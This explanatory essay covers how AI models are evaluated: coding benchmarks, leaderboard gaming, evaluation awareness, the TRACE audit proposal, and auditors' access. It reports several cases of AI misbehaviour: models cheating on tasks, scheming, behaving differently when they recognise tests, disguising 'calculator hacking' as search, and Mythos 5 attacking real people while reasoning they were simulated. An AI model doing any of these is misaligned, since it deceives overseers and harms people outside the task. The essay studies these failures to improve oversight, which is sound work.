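A change can pass every test and still be bad code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would accept a model's work. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark and launched it in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The first version had 150 tasks from 36 projects.

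The maintainers write criteria for each task and mark some as "blockers", meaning that they would reject a change that failed any of them. Such a change scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Most of the checks on behaviour are ordinary software tests. The grading software checks tests written by the agent by running them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. A language model judges style and can adapt the benchmark's tests to the names an agent chose, which should prevent faults like the one with `get_annotation`. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of wrongly accepted solutions is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

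In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of longer warnings through it and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but a later change to the function could have split the warnings in two. The task's criteria made this a blocker. Another maintainer might have let it pass, so a FrontierCode score depends partly on the taste of the people who wrote the tasks.

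Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, draws on 55% more projects, has 43% more blockers and requires larger changes. It puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, the instructions might mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a good agent should fix both. Cognition published these scores, using each model's best effort setting:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in points |
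|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores in the table grew from about 11 points to 28, so the new version separates these models much better. It also changed their order, with SWE-2 falling from third to sixth. The harder tasks may have exposed a real weakness, or the new version may measure a somewhat different skill. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because Cognition keeps the tasks private.

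### Private testing in a public ranking

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, where users submit requests and choose between answers from two unnamed models. The site turns these votes into scores for a public ranking, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. Since users keep bringing new requests, the ranking should be hard to contaminate, but it is still open to selective reporting.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed data on two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that a few developers had tested several unreleased versions at once without having to publish all the scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and Google had ten between January and March 2025.

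When a developer picks the best of several scores, the result is inflated even if the versions are identical, because the highest score tends to be a lucky one. If 27 identical versions each had a margin of error of 20 points, the best would on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

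Developers also gain data from these contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they fine-tuned a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, it had a win rate of 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automated test with similar questions, compared with 23.5% without that data. Its other abilities improved little. A developer could therefore raise its model's ranking by training it to suit the preferences of Arena's voters.

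Most of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. LMArena disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated that private testing raised a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, and that ArenaHard uses a model as its judge instead of human votes.

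LMArena is right that the ArenaHard result can't be read as a gain on the Arena itself. The paper's simulation of private testing is also weak evidence, because its authors chose how much the versions varied. The paper gives two different results for the simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and one of about 50 points from 20. But the overlapping margins of error don't resolve the main complaint, because a developer who picks the best score benefits from that kind of luck. The software developer Simon Willison added that LMArena's first response on social media didn't address the incentive to hide scores that would help people judge how well a company is doing.

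LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, the score would carry a "provisional" label until it had 2,000 new votes. A developer could avoid the label by testing only ten. Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, perhaps to three, which would do more to solve the problem.

### What the remedies cost

Test makers can replace old questions regularly, keep the questions secret, generate new tasks for each test, or have working experts write the tasks and judge the results, though each approach has drawbacks.

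| Remedy | Comparability | Transparency | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed questions | Poor, unless some models take both old and new versions | Good, since testers can publish retired questions | A continuing cost for new questions |
| Secret test set | Good while the set stays the same | Poor, since outsiders can't inspect questions or marking | Someone has to guard the set and run the tests |
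| Tasks generated on demand | Good if every batch is equally hard | Good, since testers can publish the generator | Cheap per task once the generator works |
| Judgement by working experts | Depends on the experts applying a steady standard | Good if they publish their reasons | Usually the most expensive |

Secrecy is the most popular defence for coding tests, but it makes them harder for outsiders to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of evaluation by private organisations, counts even Chatbot Arena as a private evaluator because outsiders can't see the whole process. On its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, Epoch AI labels that benchmark "Not enough info". Secrecy is also incomplete, because testers must send the questions to the developer's computers if the model runs there, and the developer could keep them.

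Generated tasks work best when software can check the answer. The clinic could have a program insert an allergy into notes that don't mention one, then check whether each summary includes it. But the program would probably write "allergic to penicillin", while a real doctor might write that the patient got hives after taking antibiotics. A vendor could also train its model on the program's output until the test became too easy.

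Experts are expensive even for a small test. At 40 hours a task, FrontierCode's first 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, which would cost $600,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. Cheaper checking can miss dozens of faulty problems, as OpenAI's original review of SWE-bench did despite about 5,100 individual assessments.

The clinic can keep its tests informative more easily than the makers of public benchmarks can, because it receives new patient notes every week. It can test the model on notes written after the model's training ended, and its main expense is paying clinicians to mark the summaries.

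### Putting different tests on one scale

When a new test replaces an old one, scores on the two aren't directly comparable. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't get worse when its FrontierCode score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can put such scores on a common scale. For a single question, the basic formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope, a, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

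The same curve can describe a whole test, with the expected score in place of P. Suppose an old and a new test both have a slope of 0.1, and we set the old test's difficulty at 130. Rearranging the formula gives

θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

A model that takes both tests lets us put them on the same scale. If it scores 73% on the old test, its ability is about 140. If it then scores 18% on the new one, the new test's difficulty must be about 155. Suppose a second model took only the old test and scored 88%, and a third took only the new test and scored 62%. Their abilities are about 150 and 160, so the third model is stronger despite its lower score.

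The result is valid only if the linking model's scores reflect its ability. If it had memorised some of the old test and would otherwise have scored 62% instead of 73%, its true ability would be about 135. The new test's difficulty would then be 150 and the third model's ability 155, so the contaminated score would have inflated the third model's rating even though that model never took the old test.

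The formula also describes saturation. On the old test, raising a model's ability from 130 to 140 increases its expected score from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 170 to 180 adds only about one percentage point.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, with an uncertainty range for each. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, and the index covers 264 models.

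Benchmarks can differ greatly in slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, the leading models would go from 20% to 80% in about two and a half years on WeirdML and about 11 months on ARC-AGI.

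The index is good for following broad progress after individual tests are no longer informative, but small differences in rating mean little. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is rated 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro is rated 161.7, but their 90% ranges, roughly 159 to 166 and 159 to 165, overlap almost entirely.

Faults in the underlying data also affect the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their best scores and may train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch reduces the first problem by running some tests itself and using independent rankings, but this doesn't fix the second. It suspects that developers of open-weight models train for particular benchmarks more than others do, which would make their models look closer to the leading ones than they are. The index still includes SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch itself labels "Flawed". Ratings can also shift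 when Epoch adds new results for other models.

A single number also does not show differences in what models are good at. A specialised medical model could get a low rating and still be the best choice for the clinic. The index does not measure whether a model follows safety rules or leaves out allergies. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method as an early attempt and calls for better ways to ensure that scores come from comparable test conditions.

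### Whether replacement is keeping pace

New coding tests are arriving fast enough to separate the leading models, but they don't stay useful for long. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after introducing it. When FrontierCode launched on 8 June 2026, the best score on its 50 hardest tasks was 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 came out the next day and scored about 30%, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. Cognition published a harder version of FrontierCode less than five months after the first.

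Some new tests are already half solved when they appear. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, unveiled in December. They removed the key piece of code behind each of 48 published computer science papers and asked agents to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, or 58%, and two Gemini models succeeded on 26 each. With 48 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank those three models.

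Coding is probably a favourable case for replacing tests, because software can check much of the work and companies that sell coding tools have a commercial reason to pay for good tests. A vendor serving a small clinic has much less money to spend, and few outsiders would build a test for its product. Even in coding, replacing a test does more to preserve the ability to rank models than to preserve outsiders' ability to check the ranking. Anyone could inspect SWE-bench Verified's problems and tests, so OpenAI could publish specific faults for others to examine. With FrontierCode, outsiders have to rely much more on Cognition.

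## Testing models that recognise a test

Even with fresh questions and fair marking, a test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Suppose the software company gives its coding agent 30,000 test tasks, and the agent never deletes a file outside the project folder. This is evidence of how the agent will treat customers' files only if it would be just as careful with them. But test tasks often look artificial, and many models can recognise that they are probably in a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

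Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web, so the results on those questions no longer measured what they were meant to. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

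### The difference between test and use

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, express the problem as a subtraction. If T is the rate of some behaviour in settings that look like tests, and D is its rate in settings that resemble ordinary use, the Evaluation Differential is

ED = T − D

The tasks should match, and the scoring rule has to be the same in both settings, because otherwise a stricter grader could be mistaken for a change in the model. Each behaviour has its own ED, since a model might be equally accurate in both settings but more honest in one.

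In the paper's worked example, a developer claims that its model will scheme (covertly pursue its own aims) in at most 10% of cases in use. The model schemes in 5% of test cases, which is within that limit. But if the ED, estimated from other evidence, is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20), or 25%, and the claim is false.

Running more tests of the same kind won't reveal a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, and averaging over both settings can hide it. For example, a model that misbehaves in every test but never in use has an average misbehaviour rate of 50% over an equal mix of the two settings. A model that misbehaves half the time in both settings has the same average, but its ED is zero, while the first model's is 100 points.

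Some claims survive a difference better than others:

| Example of a claim | If the model behaves differently in tests | The paper's term |
|---|---|---|
| The model can write working malicious software | The claim stands, because the model did it in the test | ED-stable |
| The agent ignores 3% of warnings in use | The claim weakens to "at least" or "at most" if testers know the direction of the difference, and otherwise to a rough guide | ED-degraded |
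| The agent ignores fewer than 5% of warnings in use | The claim fails if the difference puts the real rate above 5% | ED-inverted |
| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the difference | The claim counts as weakened until someone can | ED-undetermined |

A model's behaviour can differ between testing and use for reasons other than evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a model's measured sycophancy differed by 24 points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A test made up only of questions could therefore be misleading, even if the model did not recognise it as a test.

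### The TRACE procedure

The same paper proposes an audit called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). For the coding agent, it would work like this:

1. The auditor writes down the claim, the behaviour, the scoring rule, the limit, the intended use and the model version.
2. The auditor prepares the tasks in a test-like form and in a form that resembles a customer's work, then asks people who don't know which is which to sort them. Features that give the test away go on a list of cues.
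3. The auditor collects any available signs of recognition from the agent's behaviour, written reasoning and internal activations.
4. The auditor runs the tasks in both forms, estimates the ED with a margin of error, and removes the cues one at a time to see which of them matter.
5. The auditor publishes the original claim beside the narrower one that the evidence supports.

If the auditor can't construct a believable customer version, the procedure stops and the claim is ED-undetermined. This would often happen with extreme scenarios that exist only as tests. Rare failures are also hard to test for, because the software company would need another 30,000 tasks that look like real customers' work.

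So far TRACE is mostly a proposal. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied its categories to three incidents that developers had already made public, but they took no new measurements and did not estimate an ED for any. They haven't tried the sorting exercise or the replay in realistic settings. The closest thing to a replay in the three cases comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which had trained models to scheme less. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore depended on the model recognising the test. How often the trained models scheme in real use is still unknown.

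*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) measured something close to an ED without using TRACE. It compared OpenAI agents' decisions, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so a test can make a model look less safe than it is. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was for. In a separate experiment, telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. The test and real decisions were not identical, so some of the gap could reflect harder situations in the tests.

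### Four ways to measure recognition

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for any thoughts about oversight, which they call "metagaming".

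| Measure | Real conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels the transcript a test when asked | 5.38% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning includes thoughts about oversight | 0.12% | 61.87% | 76.03% | 29.06% |

The model mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or getting help with homework.

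Asking a model whether it is being tested shows that it can recognise a test, but not that it did so while working on the task. The question may also make the model suspect a test, and the wording may affect the answer. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an early study, compared 162 ways of asking.

Researchers can read a model's reasoning without asking it whether it is being tested, but they see only what the model writes down. In the table, GPT-5.2 labelled every SWE-bench transcript a test when asked, yet its reasoning never mentioned an alignment test while it was working on the tasks. This is unsurprising because SWE-bench tests coding ability, but it shows how much two measures of "awareness" can differ. Written reasoning may also become less useful over time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the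 properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In a matched comparison, testers keep the task the same and change how much it looks like a test. This measures behaviour directly, so it is the most useful method for judging a claim about how a model behaves in real use. It doesn't show why the behaviour changed, and a version that looks realistic to people may still contain cues that a model picks up.

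Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found such signs on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. This method can detect recognition that a model doesn't state. But it requires white-box access, the tool used to interpret the activations may be wrong, and a sign of recognition doesn't show that the model acted on it.

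Even a reliable detector could combine two beliefs that go with quite different behaviour if it gave a single "awareness" score. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) separated reasoning in which a model thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from reasoning in which it thought the user was testing its boundaries. On one set of safety prompts, the first kind predicted that Qwen3-32B would comply, with a gap of 24 to 46 percentage points.

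### Changing only the user's identity

Tests usually come from invented users, and this may matter more than testers have assumed. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published an experiment with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in which they changed who the user appeared to be but kept the tasks the same. Models often have information about who the user is. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the model the email address on the user's account.

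The researchers used 280 identities, with 70 in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. In the main set-up, the model saw an email address and a short memory file with the person's name and occupation. It then did four kinds of task:

- predict what it would do in an ethical dilemma, and say how confident it was
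- estimate its chance of solving a very hard question
- grade another answer from 1 to 10
- respond to a request that might or might not be harmful

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other tasks, with 100 items for each identity in each set-up. For well-known AI figures, the model was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard questions. Grades averaged 0.11 points lower, and the share of ethical-dilemma trials in which the model reasoned was 4 percentage points higher. These average differences are all small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

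Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points. It treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than average when they came from Askell, and 14 points more often when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

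The researchers then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence in their predictions than they did with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

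These results probably overstate the typical effect, because the researchers chose the two Sonnet models after a pilot in which those models showed some of the largest shifts. They chose Askell for the wider comparison because of her large effect on Claude, but she ranked only 45th of all 280 identities on another model, GLM-5.2. Two of the four tasks measured what the model said about itself, which may not match what it does. For Sonnet, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some mentions of the user.

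An auditor faces a similar problem when a model recognises the user rather than the test. A coding agent may behave differently for a safety researcher testing it from a work account than for an ordinary customer, and its reasoning may contain no sign of this. The auditor can check for this by repeating some tasks under several identities.

### Considering a test and acting on it

When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Results from those cases may still be useful, because a model can consider that it is being tested and dismiss the idea, or believe it and behave the same anyway. Under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, it should do the latter. If a model does change its behaviour, it could behave worse, as in Hsu and Arnesen's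 tests.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often recognising a test influences what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviews transcripts of safety tests, and a judge scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects recognition of the test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or in which direction. The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

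*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some direct evidence of a change in behaviour. peralice took a task designed to tempt a model into cheating and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the sister version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Hsu and Arnesen found that announcing an evaluation made no significant difference, but peralice's line also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring, which makes it more like their experiment with stated objectives. peralice calls the findings very tentative. They come from a single task, with a line chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work.

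A model's belief that it is in a test doesn't excuse bad behaviour. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

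Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. Comparing the newer models' behaviour in the test with their behaviour on matched, convincingly realistic tasks could help settle the question.

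### Building tests from real conversations

Testers can make artificial tests more realistic by removing cues. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* lists several, including words such as "testbed", a special tool for submitting answers, and oddly formal users. But its human raters often disagreed about how realistic scenarios were, so a tester's own impression isn't a reliable check.

Testing on real conversations avoids most of these problems. Williams and colleagues take conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for various kinds of misbehaviour. The rates of misbehaviour in these replies are forecasts, which OpenAI can compare with the rates in real use after release.

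GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. However, this evidence is incomplete because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that it had begun itself, while in a real forecast a new model would continue an older model's conversations. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models can detect that someone has inserted or edited their earlier replies. If a new model detects that it didn't write the earlier replies, the conversation could look artificial to it.

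The forecasts were useful but uneven. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product.

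Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI had another model simulate the responses of the agents' tools, using the original code and records of past responses. When a GPT-5.4-based judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model didn't have the code and records, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

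Developers usually can't share private conversations with outside auditors, as OpenAI notes. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the method still picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. That is good enough for a rough outside check on a developer's figures, at least for chat.

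The clinic is in a better position than most outsiders because it can run real patient notes through the same software its doctors use, and nothing about those notes would indicate to the model that the summaries would be graded.

### Whether to sample models unawares

Krywko reports a disagreement about how far to take this approach in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that test environments can't be trusted alone and that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the user-identity experiment, is not convinced by having people review random interactions, which he told Krywko "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

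For common behaviour, Chiodo has the stronger case. A random sample of what customers see is better evidence of how often a bank's service misstates a fee than any set of invented questions. Replaying conversations before release also partly answers Steinhardt. Williams and colleagues looked back at GPT-5.1 and found that an automated review of replays would have detected calculator hacking, then a new problem, before the model came out. However, this is only one success, and the fault was fairly common.

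Steinhardt's objection is much stronger for rare failures and new uses. A sample of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Old conversations also can't show what an agent will do with a tool that didn't exist at the time. The software company would have to stage those situations, even if the agent recognises them as staged. If the agent deletes the wrong files anyway, the company has found a fault worth fixing. If it behaves well, the company still needs to watch what it does for the first customers.

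## How much access an audit needs

The software company can watch what its agent does for customers. An outside auditor has only the access the developer agrees to provide, which limits the claims the auditor can check. For example, an auditor who can only send messages to a model can't examine its activations for signs that it has recognised a test.

### What each kind of access can answer

| What the auditor gets | A question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
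|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How often does the summariser omit an allergy? | Whether some untried input would make it fail |
| Output probabilities | How close did the model come to giving a harmful answer? | Why it came close |
| Internal activations | Did the model represent its situation as a test? | Whether that changed what it did |
| Weights | Which inputs break the safeguards, found by calculation instead of guesswork? | Whether a product's filters would stop them |
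| Permission to fine-tune | Would a little more training bring back a suppressed ability? | Whether anyone is likely to do it |
| Training data | Did the model train on dangerous material? | What it learned from it |
| Documents | What did the developer test, and what did it conclude? | Whether staff did what the documents describe |
| Logs | What did the agent do during an incident? | Anything that nobody logged |
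| Interviews | Why did managers accept a known risk? | Whether their account is complete |

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs has black-box access. One who also sees probabilities or some activations has grey-box access. White-box access adds the weights and gradients. A gradient measures how a small change to an input or weight would change the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access to the data, documents and other context "outside-the-box" access.

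Researchers use the terms "white-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data under grey-box access. An auditor should therefore list exactly what the developer provided rather than rely on these labels.

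Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed.

### The case against black-box audits

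In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as checking its inputs and outputs, than directly accessing its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They object to black-box audits mainly because a limited number of queries can show that a system has failures but not that it has none.

An auditor with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure. Researchers used the gradients of open models to compute some of the most effective attacks on closed models, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. An auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger through text. White-box access also lets the auditor test the model without its filters, which could otherwise hide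 its failures.

Casper and colleagues also suggest that looking inside a model could provide evidence that it lacks a fault. For example, if nobody could tell from a model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to tailor its answers to the user's politics. However, a capable model will usually represent something the user has just told it, so this test would seldom provide such evidence.

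In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur argue that an audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the system. They reason that queries show how the system behaves, work on any kind of model and expose fewer secrets than deeper access would. They don't claim that queries are always enough, and they don't specify when an auditor needs more. Neither paper measured how much each extra kind of access improves an audit.

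### Measuring what access is worth

Cen later helped to measure it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing capacity together. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose what the auditor wants to find out, such as whether a reply is a lie.
2. Choose a measure of how well the auditor does.
3. Build a "probe", a small neural network that turns the information available to the auditor into an answer. Train it on cases where the truth is known and test it on others.
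4. Set a scale for each resource: the level of access ℓ, the number of queries n, and the number of adjustable parameters in the probe p, which stands for computing capacity.
5. Train and test a probe at every combination of the three.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score, P(ℓ, n, p), so that a badly designed probe isn't mistaken for a lack of resources.
7. Draw curves through the combinations that have the same score.

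These curves of equal audit quality work like contour lines on a map. Each one satisfies

P(ℓ, n, p) = c

for some fixed score c. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. Where it runs parallel to an axis, more of that resource makes no difference.

In the lie-detection results, the largest probe had an average score of 85.0% with 1,800 transcripts of replies and 84.7% with 560 transcripts that included word probabilities. An auditor without the probabilities could therefore compensate by using about three times as many transcripts.

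Goyal and colleagues count an auditor's access from the output inwards, so "first hidden layer" in their lie-detection results means the layer nearest the output. In their manipulation results, it means the layer nearest the input.

### Fairness gaps

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding or penalising the gap during training so that its size varied widely across classifiers. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and used 253 others for the final test. The probe could make between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

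On a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. If an auditor simply counts favourable answers, the standard error of the gap is

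SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₀(1 − s₀)/n₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the two groups' rates of favourable answers and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of queries. With rates near 50%, two queries per group give a standard error of 0.5, and 50 per group reduce it to 0.1. Activations add little to that. They might still help to explain why a gap exists, which this task didn't test.

### Manipulated answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender might report the decision on a similar applicant whom the model would approve. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and, for each query, picked a similar input that received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

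The probe's score is how often it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 50%. When the probe had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 50% however many queries or parameters it had. A bare "yes" is a plausible answer to either input, so it doesn't reveal the switch.

Averaged over the other resources, the model's raw score added 8 percentage points and the hidden layer nearest the output added 6. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 5, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, while increasing the probe's size rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

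The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a comparison test that swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite prediction, without matching the model's confidence, the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection.

This experiment favours access because it assumes that a developer who fakes the answer still hands over the real activations for the substituted input. Such a developer might fake the activations too, although Goyal and colleagues point out that this is harder. Auditors would be safer if they could run the model themselves.

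### Lies by language models

The third task used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. In transcripts from an existing dataset, users asked whether simple statements were true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and had to identify the lies. The table gives the largest probe's average scores across the four models.

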